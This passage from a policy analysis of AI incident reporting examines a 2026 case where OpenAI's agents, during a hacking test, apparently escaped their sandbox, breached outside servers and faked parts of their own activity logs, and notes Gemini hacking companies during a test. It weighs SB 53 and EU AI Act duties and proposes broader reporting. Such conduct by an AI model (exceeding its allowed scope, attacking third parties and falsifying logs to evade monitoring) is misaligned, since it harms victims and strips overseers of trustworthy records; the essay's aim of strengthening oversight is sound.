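At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not intended the law to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. LawAI compared the breach with the law's four categories of critical safety incident and concluded that three did not apply. One of the law's tests for a catastrophe is damage above $1 billion, a threshold LawAI considers far too high for a simple duty to report.

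The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems to fit the description of deception. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception. Whether the breach showed a greater risk of catastrophe is debatable. LawAI thought the breach might meet one or more parts of the definition but doubted that it met the whole definition.

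LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued the company in November on the grounds that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack. A high threshold for mandatory reporting did not protect OpenAI from the lawsuit, and lowering it would not have settled who was responsible.

In Europe, OpenAI notified the AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. They consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident lists death, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights and serious harm to property or health, but not hacking. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that this breach was reportable but that future ones might not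 be. The code of practice is clearer than the act because it lists cyberattacks among the serious breaches that signatories must report within five days. The European Commission's guidance also treats serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

### What reading posts could have added

The early signs were in OpenAI's own systems. Social media could not have shown the company what its agents were doing before they reached the internet, so a lower threshold for internal alerts would have helped more than public posts. If somebody had taken the activity in May seriously, OpenAI might have stopped the test before the agents attacked anyone.

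The attack took a matter of hours, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which left little time for a warning. Even if an administrator at Hugging Face had posted about strange traffic immediately, the post probably would not have named OpenAI, because hacking victims usually see what happened to their servers before they know who did it.

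Such a post could still be useful to a developer that compares it with its own records. Suppose a website owner complains that unknown automated traffic has broken into a server, and there is a 0.5% chance that one company's agents were responsible. This is below the triage desk's 2% threshold, so the post doesn't justify an hour of review. But if a program can compare the time and the server's address with the agents' records for a tenth of the effort, the threshold falls to 0.2%, and the comparison is worthwhile. For such breaches, system administrators' posts on security forums would probably be better sources than complaints from chatbot users.

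The comparison depends on accurate records, and the OpenAI agents had altered some of theirs. The federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs, and GovAI wants more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions to its operator. Without these, a developer could search for its agents' traffic, find nothing and wrongly conclude that somebody else was responsible.

Other cases from 2026 suggest that posts by affected organisations deserve attention. In September, Mission Local described a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the previously undisclosed hijacking of a German website in May. The site's owner may have noticed the hijacking months earlier. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Fischer and Presta report that it did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for a comment. Public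 monitoring could have shortened these delays only if a victim had posted something that an outsider could connect to an AI agent.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers create inbound channels for reports of control incidents and for information from affected third parties. A victim could use such a channel to privately send server logs that it would never post on X. Governments need equivalent channels. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then e-mailed a general public inbox. The company had waited to finish its internal investigation, and later apologised for not sharing preliminary findings sooner. If nobody monitors an inbox closely, an alert sent there can lose much of its lead time before anyone reads it.

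### Proposals to widen reporting

The breach has increased support for broader duties. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of the most serious cases, and wants developers to be required to preserve specified data. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local that an earlier bill would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

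Developers already have some ways to warn one another. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement that lets companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities, but it found few details of how they use it. Such a private agreement also does not warn regulators or the organisation that an agent has attacked.

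Broader definitions bring in more reports of less serious events. Apollo Research compares this to the problem a company's cybersecurity team faces, which is that it will miss attacks if it defines an incident too narrowly and waste time if it defines one too broadly. Apollo Research proposes that developers notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security. A 24-hour limit makes sense when *B* falls quickly, but applying it to every near miss would produce a constant flow of half-investigated reports.

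Developers and regulators could use the tiers to collect near misses without overwhelming anyone. A developer could send the regulator a short monthly file of them, which the regulator would store, opening an inquiry only if a pattern emerged or a single case looked serious enough. Storing a record takes far less work than opening an inquiry, so the threshold for sending one can be much lower than 29%. The regulator could then compare the file with what its own pipeline found in public posts. If users had reported 30 agents deleting files without permission and the developer's file listed two, the regulator would have a good reason to ask how the company looks for such cases.
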